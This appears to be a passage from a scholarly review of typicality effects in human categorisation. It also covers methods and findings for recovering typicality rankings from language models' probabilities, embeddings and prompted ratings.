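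To defend the two-stage account, Shoben and colleagues asked 29 other students to rate how easily the first thing could become the second. By this measure the rare pairs were the most closely related, followed by the common pairs and then the absurd ones, which matches the order of the response times. But they chose this measure after seeing the times. The account is hard to test if researchers can choose a new measure of relatedness whenever the old one fails, and Shoben and colleagues conceded that adding another measure might create as many problems as it solved.

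### Words that occur together

If the typicality effect comes from how often people meet two words together, a count of how often the words occur together in text should predict response times. Researchers had mostly estimated this frequency from people's ratings or from production frequency, both of which may partly reflect meaning. Shoben and colleagues therefore counted how often each item appeared within two lines of its category name in Kučera and Francis's sample of written English. They compared the counts with response times that Anderson and Reder had collected for pairs such as turnip and vegetable.

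The counts did not correlate with the response times (.00), and they correlated only weakly with production frequency (.22) and with people's ratings of how often the words occur together (.23). Those ratings correlated much more strongly with typicality (.70), so people may base them partly on how well the words fit together in meaning.

This is weak evidence against associative search. The words in most pairs rarely appeared together in the sample, so chance had a large effect on which pairs seemed frequent. Shoben and colleagues concluded only that an objective count gave no evidence that frequency causes the typicality effect. A much larger collection of text would provide a fairer test.

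### Familiarity

McCloskey suggested in 1980 that people might confirm typical items faster only because they are more familiar with them. If so, the typicality effect would reveal little about categories, since people respond faster to familiar things in many tasks. Familiarity may also influence the typicality ratings themselves. Malt and Smith examined this possibility in 1982 in *The role of familiarity in determining typicality*.

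*Associative and Similarity-based Processes in Categorization Decisions* (Hampton, 1997) tested McCloskey's suggestion with 531 items in 12 categories. Separate groups of British students had already rated the items' typicality and familiarity, with instructions explaining the difference. Sixty other students then judged whether the items belonged to the categories. The less familiar an item was, the longer it tended to take to confirm, with an average correlation of .56.

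Hampton used multiple regression, a method that estimates the effect of each measure while holding the others constant. Across all the categories, familiarity no longer predicted response times once the analysis included typicality, production frequency and the number of people who did not know the word. Response times rose by about 6 milliseconds for each additional 1 per cent of people who did not know the word. Typicality remained the strongest predictor. McCloskey's concern therefore seems justified mainly for words such as "sampan", which some participants may not know at all.

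The results differed between categories. For clothing, familiarity was a better predictor than typicality, which did not enter the final equation. A researcher who studied only clothing might have concluded that McCloskey was right.

### The strength of the link

The association between an item and its category can be much stronger in one direction than the other. Instance dominance is how strongly the category name brings the item to mind, and category dominance is how strongly the item brings the category to mind. For example, "butterfly" readily suggests "insect", but "insect" suggests many other creatures before a butterfly. In 1973 Loftus found that people confirmed this pair faster when "butterfly" came first. They confirmed shrimp and seafood faster when "seafood" came first.

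Chumbley reported in 1986 that these associations explained the whole typicality effect. Typicality predicted nothing about response times beyond what the strength of the associations did, whether the item or the category came first. But Casey partly repeated the study in 1992 and found that typicality was a significant predictor in every condition. The associations mattered mainly when they could help people guess the second word. Larochelle and Pineau obtained results much like Casey's in 1994, with typicality as the strongest predictor.

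Hampton suggests that guessing explains Chumbley's result, because Chumbley used only nine categories and repeated them many times. People who saw the item first could often guess the category, so the strength of the link between item and category would predict their speed even if they normally judge membership by comparing features. All three studies also used only four to eight items per category, too few to represent the full range of typicality and association.

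### Association against similarity

Hampton's experiment avoided these problems by showing the category first and then a long list of items, which left people about a 1 per cent chance of guessing the next one. Hampton measured association by production frequency and similarity by typicality. Neither measure is pure, but naming birds requires people to retrieve them from memory, and rating a bird's typicality requires them to compare it with others.

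On their own, the two measures predicted response times about equally well, with average correlations of .66 for typicality (where a higher rating means less typical) and −.65 for production frequency. When Hampton analysed all the categories together, typicality explained 5.6 per cent of the variance in response times beyond what the other measures explained, and production frequency explained 1.3 per cent. A correlation of .66 corresponds to about 44 per cent of the variance, so the other measures could account for most of what typicality predicts.

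Even with the other measures held constant, going from the most to the least typical rating added 292 milliseconds to response times, compared with 103 milliseconds for going from the highest to the lowest production frequency. Each additional letter added 7 milliseconds. Hampton acknowledges that the analysis may overstate how reliable these effects are, because it used averages over people.

The measures differed more clearly in predicting whether people accepted an item. Typicality predicted this well, even when the ratings came only from people who thought the item was a member, and production frequency did not improve the prediction. If people had rejected items because they couldn't find a stored link, they should have rejected rarely named items more often. Hampton concludes that finding a link may be enough for someone to say yes, but that failing to find one is not a reason to say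 no.

In a second experiment, Hampton chose items that separated typicality from how often people named them. One set of 64 items contained typical members, such as the nightingale, and atypical ones, such as the penguin, that people named about equally often and found about equally familiar. The other set contained frequently named members, such as the eagle, and rarely named ones, such as the cuckoo, that were about equally typical and familiar. Ninety-six students took part, and each saw only one set.

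Half of the students saw only unrelated false items and were told to answer quickly. The others saw mostly related false items and were told to be careful. Before the main task, all the students judged half of the items against a broader category, for example whether a cuckoo is a creature. Hampton expected this to strengthen the weaker associations without making untypical items more similar to the category. The table gives the differences in mean response time, in milliseconds, between untypical and typical items and between rarely and frequently named items.

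| Effect | Easy task, new items | Easy task, items seen before | Hard task, new items | Hard task, items seen before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 23 | 22 | 114 | 100 |
| Production frequency | 42 | 1 | 57 | 54 |

Making the task harder increased the typicality effect for new items by 91 milliseconds, but increased the effect of production frequency by only 15 milliseconds. The evidence-accumulation account predicts this, because a careful person needs more evidence, which takes longer to collect for untypical items. A general slowing of all responses would have increased both effects. McCloskey and Glucksberg's earlier experiment could not rule out general slowing, because their typical items were also the ones people named more often.

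Seeing the items beforehand removed the effect of production frequency in the easy task and left the typicality effect almost unchanged. The effect of production frequency remained in the hard task, which Hampton had not expected. Students made more errors on untypical items in the hard task and on rarely named items in the easy one. When speed mattered and none of the false items was related to its category, they may have relied on any association they could find.

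The evidence for these differences is good but not overwhelming. The increase in the typicality effect only just reached statistical significance in a test that allowed for variation among both people and words. Hampton also changed both the false items and the instructions at once, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. However, an earlier study by Hampton found a similar pattern. Adding related false items increased the typicality effect from 18 to 48 milliseconds, while the effect of production frequency stayed about the same, at 40 and 37 milliseconds.

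People therefore seem to use both association and similarity, and the task affects how much they rely on each. When production frequency and familiarity were matched, the typicality effect was about five times as large in the hard task as in the easy one, so how much of the effect is due to typicality itself depends on the task.

### What a new study should measure

A researcher who wants to know what a ranking or a response time depends on should collect the following for every item:

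- Typicality ratings, with a separate answer for items that the rater thinks are not members.
- The proportion of people who accept the item as a member when they have plenty of time.
- The attributes that people list for it, from which to calculate family resemblance.
- Ratings of how well it serves the purpose of the category, and of how often people come across it as a member.
- Production frequency, and how often people name the category when they see the item.
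- Familiarity, and separately the percentage of people who don't know the word.
- Word length, word frequency and whether the word has another meaning, as "bass" and "perch" do.

The measures should come from similar people and be about equally reliable. If typicality ratings come from 100 people and familiarity ratings from ten, typicality may appear to be the better predictor just because its averages contain less error. In Hampton's first experiment, the typicality, familiarity and production frequency measures were about equally reliable, with an average reliability of .92 within each category.

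## Reading a ranking from a model's word probabilities and embeddings

Hampton's experiments separated two things that help people confirm that a robin is a bird: how strongly they associate the two words, and how similar robins are to other birds. The roughly corresponding measurements in a language model are the probability it gives to "bird" after a phrase about a robin, and the closeness of its embeddings of "robin" and "bird". Researchers can use either measurement to rank category members without asking the model how typical each one is.

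### Scoring items by probability

The researcher scores each bird by giving the model words such as "A robin is a" and recording the log-probability of "bird" as the next word, then ranks the birds from highest to lowest log-probability. If "bird" has a probability of .20 after "A robin is a" and .08 after "A penguin is a", the log-probabilities are −1.61 and −2.53, so the robin ranks higher.

The researcher could also start from the category and measure the probability of "robin". This is closer to the production task, but it favours common words. Suppose a collection of text has 100 sentences that begin "A robin is a", 20 of which continue with "bird", and 1,000 that begin "A chicken is a", 100 of which continue with "bird". The probability of "bird" is then .20 for the robin and .10 for the chicken. Among the sentences that continue with "bird", however, chickens outnumber robins five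 to one, because people write about chickens more often. The two probabilities are related as follows:

log p(item | category) = log p(category | item) + log p(item) − log p(category)

The last term is the same for every bird, so the two rankings can differ only because some birds' names are more common than others.

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, give two more reasons not to have the model predict the item. The word "an" rules out "robin" and "penguin", so it raises the probability of "ostrich" and "eagle" however typical they are. Models also split many words into pieces. RoBERTa, a 2019 model, splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich". Some methods score a word by hiding one piece at a time, and "ich" is almost certain when "ostr" is visible, so "ostrich" gets a misleadingly high score. When the model predicts the category instead,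 the predicted word is always "bird", so its frequency, article and spelling are the same for every item.

The wording of the sentence can still distort the ranking. A model may give "bird" a low probability after "A penguin is a" partly because writers often continue with "flightless". Words with several meanings can also distort the ranking, since a bat can be an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

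On Rosch's scale, lower ratings mean more typical members, so perfect agreement with the log-probabilities would give a correlation of −1 unless the researcher subtracts each rating from 8 or changes the sign of the correlation.

### Results from probabilities

Misra and colleagues scored all 565 items in Rosch's ten categories by the probability each model gave the category name. They tested models that predict each word from the words before it, such as GPT-2, and models that learned to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides, such as BERT and RoBERTa. The correlations with Rosch's ratings ranged from .24 to .41, so a model puts two randomly drawn items in the same order as people about 58 to 63 per cent of the time.

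They compared these models with a 5-gram model, which predicts a word only from how often sequences of up to five words, such as "A robin is a bird", occur in English Wikipedia. The 5-gram model had the lowest correlation, but it came close to several of the smaller neural models. The neural models' correlations may therefore partly reflect how often people write such sentences. Shoben and colleagues had found no relation between how often words occur together and response times, but their sample of text was far smaller.

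Larger models generally agreed better with people. Across the models, apart from one family called ALBERT, the correlation between size and agreement was .82.

The second test used another effect of typicality. People are more willing to conclude that all birds have an unfamiliar property after learning that robins have it than after learning that penguins do. Misra and colleagues gave the models sentences such as "Robins can dax" and measured the log-probability of "All birds can dax". They tested 12,180 pairs of sentences, using made-up words so that the properties could not have appeared in the models' training text.

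A model might give the second sentence a high probability just because it repeats "can dax". To measure this tendency, the researchers also recorded the probability of a conclusion about an unrelated category, such as fruits. They then shuffled the words of the first sentence to see how much the model relied on individual words. Together, these two controls explained 43 per cent of the variance in the scores. After the researchers statistically removed the influence of these controls, the correlations with typicality were between .27 and .45. Model size made almost no difference this time. The 5-gram model could not do this task because the item was too far back in the text to affect its predictions.

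Misra and colleagues concluded that exposure to text alone is not enough to learn typicality. The models they tested date from 2018 to 2020 and are tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about what models can learn from text. Larger models did better in the first test, which was already a reason to expect more from models larger than those tested.

### Scoring items by embeddings

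Rosch suggested that the more typical a member is, the more easily its name can replace the category name in a sentence. "A bird sang outside the window" still sounds natural if "robin" replaces "bird", but not if "penguin" does. Connell and Ramscar (2001) noted the parallel with models that represent words by their contexts. In such models, a typical member's embedding should be close to the category name's.

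The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researcher can compare each item with the embedding of the category name or with the average of all the members' embeddings, which is a simple kind of prototype.

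The next table shows the results of both methods, and of the probability method, for five birds. All the numbers are invented, and each embedding has only two numbers so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. The embedding of "bird" is (4, 3).

| Bird | Human rating (1 is best) | Log-probability of "bird" | Embedding | Similarity to "bird" | Similarity to the average member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
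| Robin | 1.2 | −1.61 | (3, 4) | .96 | .99 |
| Sparrow | 1.4 | −1.39 | (5, 12) | .86 | .93 |
| Eagle | 2.0 | −2.30 | (12, 5) | .97 | .92 |
| Ostrich | 4.0 | −2.12 | (5, 0) | .80 | .69 |
| Penguin | 4.8 | −2.53 | (0, 5) | .60 | .72 |

The robin's similarity to "bird" is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or .96. The average of the members' vectors is (5, 5.2). The imaginary model's agreement with people depends on the method. After we reverse the human scale, the Spearman correlation with the human order is .80 for the log-probabilities, .70 for similarity to the name and .90 for similarity to the average.

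The average member also depends on which items are on the list. If the researcher added ten seabirds, the average would move towards them and the penguin might rank higher. Comparing items with the category name avoids this, but the ranking then depends on a single word, which may have uses unrelated to the category.

### Results from one embedding per word

Older models such as Word2Vec and GloVe give each word a static embedding, which is the same in every sentence. Heyman and Heyman (2019), in *Can prediction-based distributional semantic models predict typicality?*, used these embeddings to predict typicality ratings in Dutch and English. Over seven experiments, models that learn by predicting neighbouring words performed modestly, and no better than an older kind of model that counts which words occur together. Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture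 Human Concepts?*, reported a mean correlation of .29 for Word2Vec over 16 categories.

Vemuri and colleagues extended the test to 27 categories and a wider range of models. They compared each item with the average member and found that using the category name gave similar results. These are some of their mean correlations over all the categories:

| Model | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| MiniLM | .43 |
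| GloVe | .42 |
| Sentence-T5, largest version | .41 |
| Sentence-T5, smallest version | .33 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | .30 |
| Word2Vec | .22 |
| XLNet | .09 |

The much older GloVe did almost as well as MiniLM, so newer models are not always better on this test. The results also varied widely between categories, with a standard deviation of .15 for MiniLM.

The human data in this study were production frequencies from about 250 people, who had 30 seconds to list members of each category. Because production frequency depends somewhat on how common a word is, the agreement between models and people may partly reflect how common the words are.

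Vemuri and colleagues also tested models that process images. The best of these reached a correlation of only .15, but combining MiniLM with the image model AlexNet raised the correlation to .50. They fitted and tested the combination on the same human scores, so adding a second predictor could not have worsened the fit. We would need a test on new items to know how much the images helped.

### Separating the senses of a word

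A static embedding of "orange" mixes the word's meanings as a fruit, a colour and a company. A person rating how typical an orange is as a fruit presumably thinks only of the fruit. Models such as BERT can separate these meanings to some extent, because they produce a different embedding for each occurrence of a word. They build these contextual embeddings in a series of layers, and each layer uses the surrounding words to revise the previous layer's embedding.

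In *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks*, Renner, Denis and colleagues (2023) tested whether separating a word's senses helps. They collected 300 Wikipedia sentences for each word and recorded its embedding in each. One method averaged each word's embeddings. Another grouped them into clusters, which should roughly correspond to senses, and used the highest similarity between any item cluster and any category cluster. "Orange" and "fruit" would then match on the sense they share.

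They also used WordNet, a database in which people have arranged the senses of English words into a hierarchy. This table gives the mean correlation across categories for Rosch's ratings and for those Morrow and Duffy collected in Britain in 2005.

| Method | British young adults | British older adults | Rosch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | .32 | .30 | .06 |
| Word2Vec | .26 | .30 | .34 |
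| BERT, probability of the category | .34 | .28 | .40 |
| BERT, probability of the item | .40 | .39 | .30 |
| BERT, averaged embeddings | .43 | .41 | .30 |
| BERT, sense clusters | .47 | .45 | .39 |
| WordNet | .47 | .46 | .45 |
| Sense clusters and WordNet combined | .55 | .53 | .53 |

Of the two probability methods, predicting the item works better for the British ratings, which are related to word frequency, and worse for Rosch's, which are not. We would expect this effect of frequency from the formula relating the two probabilities, although BERT's probabilities need not obey it exactly.

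Sense clusters gave higher correlations than averages for all three groups of raters. The improvement was largest for tools, at .21, and "tool" has more senses in WordNet than any other category name in the British set. But the clusters did worse than the averages for insects and musical instruments, so the number of senses doesn't fully explain where the clusters help.

The WordNet score combines an item's place in the hierarchy with how common it is. It uses information content (IC), which is higher for rarer concepts:

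similarity = 2 × IC(nearest shared ancestor) / (IC(item) + IC(category))

If an item belongs to the category in WordNet, their nearest shared ancestor is the category itself. Among these items, the score depends only on IC(item), so more common ones rank higher. The correlation with Rosch's ratings was −.01 for birds and .66 for furniture. The furniture correlation is probably higher because the list includes things such as radios, which WordNet classes as electronic equipment. Much of WordNet's success with Rosch's ratings may therefore come from picking out doubtful members rather than ordering the clear ones.

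The BERT and WordNet rankings had different errors, so combining them helped. WordNet ranked the swallow 5th among the British birds and BERT ranked it 22nd, while the combined score ranked it 11th, as people did. But combining them did not always help. People ranked the owl 12th, and the combined score ranked it 4th.

The correlations of .39 to .47 from the sense clusters are evidence of what BERT learned from text, but those above .5 are not, because they rely on WordNet, which people compiled by hand. The sense-cluster correlations are slightly inflated, because Renner and colleagues tested every layer against the human ratings and reported the best one.

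### Category boundaries without typicality

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports the most extensive test of embeddings so far. It compares more than 40 models with the ratings from Rosch's two studies and from McCloskey and Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, compared with 340 million in BERT-large.

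They first grouped the items by their embeddings, without using the category names, and compared the groups with the human categories. They scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement at each model's best layer averaged about .55, so the groups matched much of the human division into birds, furniture and so on.

The embeddings agreed much less with typicality, and most of the correlations were below .2. The next table gives the correlations with Rosch's 1975 ratings for the static embeddings at the model's input and for the layer that was best at grouping items.

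| Model | Static embeddings | Best layer for grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | .35 | – |
| GloVe | .33 | – |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, text part | .32 | .06 |
| BERT-large | .28 | .15 |
| T5-large | .26 | .23 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | .16 | .02 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | .11 | .13 |
| Phi-1 | .05 | .19 |

Shani and colleagues argue that language models compress information more than people do, and so lose the finer structure of categories. They scored sets of categories by how many bits it takes to identify an item within them and how widely the members' embeddings are spread. Groups formed from the models' embeddings scored better than human categories. But the researchers formed those groups by looking for a small spread between embeddings, so human categories were unlikely to score as well. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that compression explains the low correlations.

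They also describe the typicality correlations as systematically weaker at the layer that groups items best. For Rosch's 1975 items, the correlation fell in 15 models and rose in 13, so the difference is much less consistent than they say. The correlation fell sharply in CLIP but rose in Phi-1.

### One correlation or many

Shani and colleagues appear to have calculated one correlation for each set of norms, without separating the categories. A correlation over all 552 items from 1975 has to be above about .083 to be statistically significant. They mark .084 as significant but not .082, which fits a single correlation.

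Pooling the categories can hide agreement. Suppose people rate three birds 1.0, 3.0 and 5.0, and three pieces of furniture 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, where lower means more typical. In a model, the birds' similarities to "bird" are .70, .65 and .60, and the furniture items' similarities to "furniture" are .40, .35 and .30. The model matches the human order perfectly within each category, but the rank correlation over all six items is only .71, because every bird is closer to its category name than any piece of furniture is.

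Pooling does not explain all of the low figures. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) calculated the correlations separately for each category, using GPT-2 and versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The correlations from static embeddings were generally weak and scattered around zero. The few strong ones were inconsistent across models. For example, one category had a strongly negative correlation in many models but a strongly positive one in Llama.

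Splitting words into pieces may also lower the scores for static embeddings. If a model has no single embedding for "ostrich", the researcher has to average the embeddings of its pieces, which may have little to do with birds. Llama splits the items in these norms into 2.19 pieces on average, compared with 1.65 for BERT. But Gemma also averages 1.65, and its correlations with Rosch's 1975 ratings were only .08 to .14, about half of BERT's or less. Splitting therefore can't be the main reason for the difference between BERT and Gemma.

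### Layers and similarity measures

In a modern model, the static embedding at the input is only a starting point for the calculations in later layers. Bolik and colleagues found that these embeddings barely recovered the human categories, scoring .06 to .12, while contextual embeddings scored about .5 in some layers. Static embeddings that hardly separate birds from furniture are unlikely to rank the birds correctly, so a low typicality correlation at that stage is weak evidence about the model as a whole.

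The best layer also depends on what the researcher does with the embeddings. When Renner and colleagues averaged BERT's embeddings over many sentences, layer 1 gave the best results, but when they used sense clusters, layer 10 did. In later layers, a word's embedding varies more with its context, which helps to separate senses but makes an average less meaningful. Shani and colleagues put every word in the same short sentence frame, as in "This is a robin", which provides little context for distinguishing senses.

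*Approximating Cognitive Representations Using Space* (Starr, Winship and van Schijndel, 2026) mentions earlier findings that models' embeddings occupy a narrow region of the available space, and that a few "rogue" dimensions can dominate cosine similarity. For example, suppose "bird" is (50, 4, 3), "robin" is (50, 3, 4) and "penguin" is (50, −4, 3). The similarities to "bird" are .9996 for the robin and .987 for the penguin. Without the first number, they would be .96 and −.28. If only the robin's first number changed, to 15, its similarity would fall to .974, below the penguin's. Subtracting the average embedding and putting every dimension on the same scale reduces this problem.

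Bolik and colleagues used a different measure, based on sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that break an embedding down into a long list of often interpretable features, only a few of which are active at a time. The similarity of two words was the number of active features they shared, divided by the number active in at least one of them. If "robin" had ten active features, "bird" had eight and they shared six, the similarity would be 6/12, or .5.

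This measure's correlations with typicality again varied around zero for most categories, and its rankings were closer to those from cosine similarity than to people's. This makes it less likely that cosine similarity alone explains the poor agreement with people. But the features came from the same models' embeddings, so the new measure could not recover anything those embeddings lacked.

### Whether the models lack knowledge of typicality

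BERT's correlation with Rosch's 1975 typicality ratings depends heavily on the method. It was .15 at the layer that grouped items best, .28 with static embeddings, .39 with sense clusters and .40 with the probability of the category name. These figures are not strictly comparable, because they come from two sizes of BERT and slightly different lists of items. But BERT had no further training between the measurements, so the lowest figure cannot be a good estimate of what it had learned.

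A low correlation shows that a particular score does not follow typicality. The model may still encode typicality in another layer, or in a form that cosine similarity does not detect. Similarly, a person may know that robins are typical birds even if the speed at which they read the word "robin" does not make this obvious. A high correlation is more informative, provided that it is not due to word frequency, non-members on the list or a lucky choice of layer.

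The evidence is more consistently negative for recent models that generate text, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Two groups of researchers have found little sign of typicality in these models' static or contextual embeddings, using two measures of similarity. However, neither group used sense clusters or the probability of the category name, the methods that worked best for BERT. A model can also produce suitable words after "robin" even if the embedding of "robin" is not close to that of "bird" and cosine similarity is a poor guide to how the two words are related.

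Commercial models such as GPT and Claude are harder to test in this way because their developers do not release the internal embeddings. Vemuri and colleagues suggest studying them through prompts instead. This may give clearer results, since *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that 105 models asked to name one member of a category often gave the same answer, which was usually not the most common word.

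A better test of the embeddings would apply all of these methods to the same models and the same items. The researcher would choose the layer and the similarity measure using half of the categories, then calculate the correlation separately for each category in the other half. If the correlations were still near zero, the method would be a much less likely cause.

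## Asking a model to rate category members

The most direct way to get a typicality ranking from a language model is to ask it Rosch's question and record the number it writes. This number is a prompted rating, because the text a user gives a model is called a prompt. The method works even with commercial models whose embeddings are not public.

### From a prompt to a ranking

Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, describe a procedure for using models to estimate properties of words, such as how concrete or familiar they are, and most of it also applies to typicality. The prompt includes the item, the category, the meaning of each end of the scale, and an instruction to answer only with a number.

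A few sample ratings can also help, because a model without them may rate everything near the middle of the scale. The samples should come from categories outside the study. If the study covers birds, for example, telling the model that a robin deserves the top score gives away one of the answers.

Conde and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation for every item, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. But in most norming studies people saw the whole list, and they seem to have adjusted their use of the scale to it. Giving the model the whole list is closer to what people did, but it makes mistakes more likely. For example, if the model skips an item, every later rating is matched to the wrong word. Asking the model to repeat each word with its rating makes such mistakes easy to find, though Conde and colleagues warn that asking for anything extra can make the ratings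 worse.

Models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 0, the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so repeating the question adds little. At higher temperatures, a researcher can repeat the question and average the answers. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, compared the two approaches using ten models and 14 kinds of word rating, none of them typicality. The average of five answers at a higher temperature had a correlation with people's ratings about .03 higher than that of the single most probable answer.

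The last step is to turn the averages into ranks. This table uses invented ratings on a scale where 7 is the best example.

| Bird | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Sparrow | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Eagle | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.7 | 3 |
| Ostrich | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Penguin | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

If people ranked the birds in the order of the table, without ties, the Spearman correlation would be .95.

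Running one model three times is more like asking one person three times than asking three people. Averaging the runs reduces random variation but leaves whatever is specific to that model. In Kriegmair and Wulff's data, about 17 per cent of the variation in ratings came from consistent differences in how particular models rated particular words. Averaging over several models might cancel some of these differences, as averaging over people does.

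### Rating whole lists

Heyman and Heyman (2023), in *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, whole lists of category members to rate. They compared its ratings with Morrow and Duffy's British ratings and with a Dutch set, whose items they gave in English translation. The correlations with people's mean ratings averaged .64 for younger British adults, .60 for older ones and .58 for the Dutch students.

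For the younger British adults, ChatGPT's Spearman correlation was .63, while Renner and colleagues reached .55 by combining BERT and WordNet. Heyman and Heyman got the .63 without trying several prompts and keeping the best.

ChatGPT did very well in some categories and very badly in others. Its ratings of musical instruments had a correlation of .92 with the Dutch average, higher than that of any of the 28 students who rated them. Its ratings of birds had a correlation of only .19, lower than any student's.

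When Heyman and Heyman repeated the task a few days later, ChatGPT's two sets of ratings correlated at about .85 on average, close to the .87 that Barsalou found for people tested a day apart. For the Dutch birds, the correlation was .69. Correcting for this random variation, by dividing by the square root of .69, raises the estimated correlation with people's ratings of those birds only from .19 to .23, so randomness explains very little of the poor match.

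### Five languages

Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, tested whether a model's rankings vary between languages as people's do. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, and eight categories: animals, clothes, fruits, musical instruments, professions, sports, vegetables and vehicles.

The researchers prompted the model to answer as a 35-year-old living in a particular country, with deep knowledge of its culture and daily life. In the same prompt, they explained typicality effects and asked for a rating from 1 to 10, with decimals allowed. They had GPT-4o translate the prompts into each language. They asked about one item at a time, ran each prompt ten times, averaged the ratings and ranked the items.

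The table gives the mean Spearman correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings over the eight categories, along with outside researchers' estimates of each language's share of the training text.

| Language | People who supplied the human data | Time per category | Correlation | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 200 students | 30 seconds | .74 | 2.9% |
| English | 246 adults | 30 seconds | .69 | 28% |
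| German | 20 people | no limit | .46 | 1.8% |
| Spanish | 284 students | 60 seconds | .44 | 2.8% |
| Portuguese | over 300 children | 30 to 90 seconds | .17 | 2.3% |

Gupta and colleagues expected better agreement in languages with more training text. The five languages' rankings by agreement and by amount of training text correlate at .6, but with so few languages a correlation that high would arise by chance about one time in six. French is the clearest exception, since it has the best agreement but only about a tenth as much text as English.

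The quality of the human data may matter more. The Portuguese data came from children aged 3 to 12, although the model was answering as a 35-year-old. The German data came from only 20 people.

All five sets are also production norms, which rank items by how many people name them, whereas the model rated typicality. A correlation of .69 therefore depends both on how well the model matches people's typicality judgements and on how well those judgements match the production norms.

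Human rankings from different languages correlated at between .25 and .71, with English and French the highest. Spanish and Portuguese correlated at only .48. The comparisons were limited to items that appeared in all five sets, which included 15 animals but only six vehicles and six items of clothing. A random ordering of six items would produce a correlation of .77 or higher about one time in 20.

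The model's rankings in different languages correlated with each other at between .33 and .78. Pairs of languages that were more alike in the human data also tended to be more alike in the model's (r = .65, p = .042). That p-value is probably too low, since each language appears in four of the ten pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent.

For most pairs of languages that didn't include Portuguese, the model's rankings were more alike than people's. Its rankings in French, German and Spanish also correlated above .58 with English speakers' ranking. The model may therefore have given much the same order whatever country it was told to imagine.

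Newer models also seem to understate the differences between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares estimates from four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with ratings of everyday behaviour from 90 societies. On average, the models estimated differences between societies at less than half their real size, and asking in the local language helped only modestly.

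Giving a model a persona may have little effect in other tasks too. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), telling models to answer as native Italian speakers did not significantly change how well they matched people's judgements of made-up words.

Information about the words can help much more than a persona. Siew, Chang and Wong (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor*, had GPT-4o rate how pleasant words found only in Singapore English were, such as "shiok". When the prompt said that the words were Singapore English, the correlation between the model's ratings and Singaporeans' ratings rose from .42 to .78. This presumably helped the model identify the words, whereas a persona adds no new information about an apple.

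### Books and tweets

Researchers had already asked models to rate longer texts. Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, gave GPT-4 descriptions of 1,000 books and asked how typical each was of the mystery genre, from 0 to 100. They averaged 20 answers for each book, and these averages had a correlation of .92 with people's average ratings. Half of the books were not mysteries, so much of the agreement came from telling mysteries apart from other books. Among the mysteries alone, the correlation was .76.

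They also asked how typical 900 tweets by members of the US Congress were of each party. For the Democratic Party, the correlation was .89 among all the tweets but .58 among those by Democrats.

### Newer models

The ratings of category members described here come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and there seem to be no published ratings from the leading models of 2026. The correlations of .6 to .7 therefore do not show how well current models would do.

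Studies of related tasks suggest that newer models would do better, but not on everything. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one task the models rated nouns on scales that people had also used, such as how strongly a word relates to colour or taste. The best model's correlation with people was only about .1 below the correlation between groups of people, and larger models did better.

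*Hey, guess what* (2026) reports much weaker agreement about which events are typical. Of 28 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above .4 on both kinds of event in the test, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) found that models without special training for the task gave estimates of how memorable words and sentences are that did not correlate with human data. A good result for one kind of judgement is therefore a poor guide to another, so researchers need to run the typicality test itself on current models.

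### Recalling published norms

Rosch's ratings were published in 1975, and later norms are available online, so a model may have seen them in training. It could then reproduce people's ratings without working out how typical each category member is. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could recall items from four widely used psychological questionnaires, knew how to score them, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. Models may also recall published typicality norms, but this finding doesn't show that they do, because a popular questionnaire probably appears in far more texts than a table of typicality ratings.

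There are two ways to test for recall:

- Add items that are not in any published norms, collect human ratings for old and new items together, and compare the model's agreement on each. If it is much worse on the new items, recall is a likely reason, provided that both sets cover a similar range of typicality.
- Collect new ratings for the whole study and keep them offline until the model has been tested.

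Collecting new ratings from people is fairly quick. Conde and colleagues estimate that a person can give about 1,000 ratings an hour and that 10 to 15 people are usually enough for reliable averages. At that rate, 15 people could each rate 300 items in under 20 minutes.

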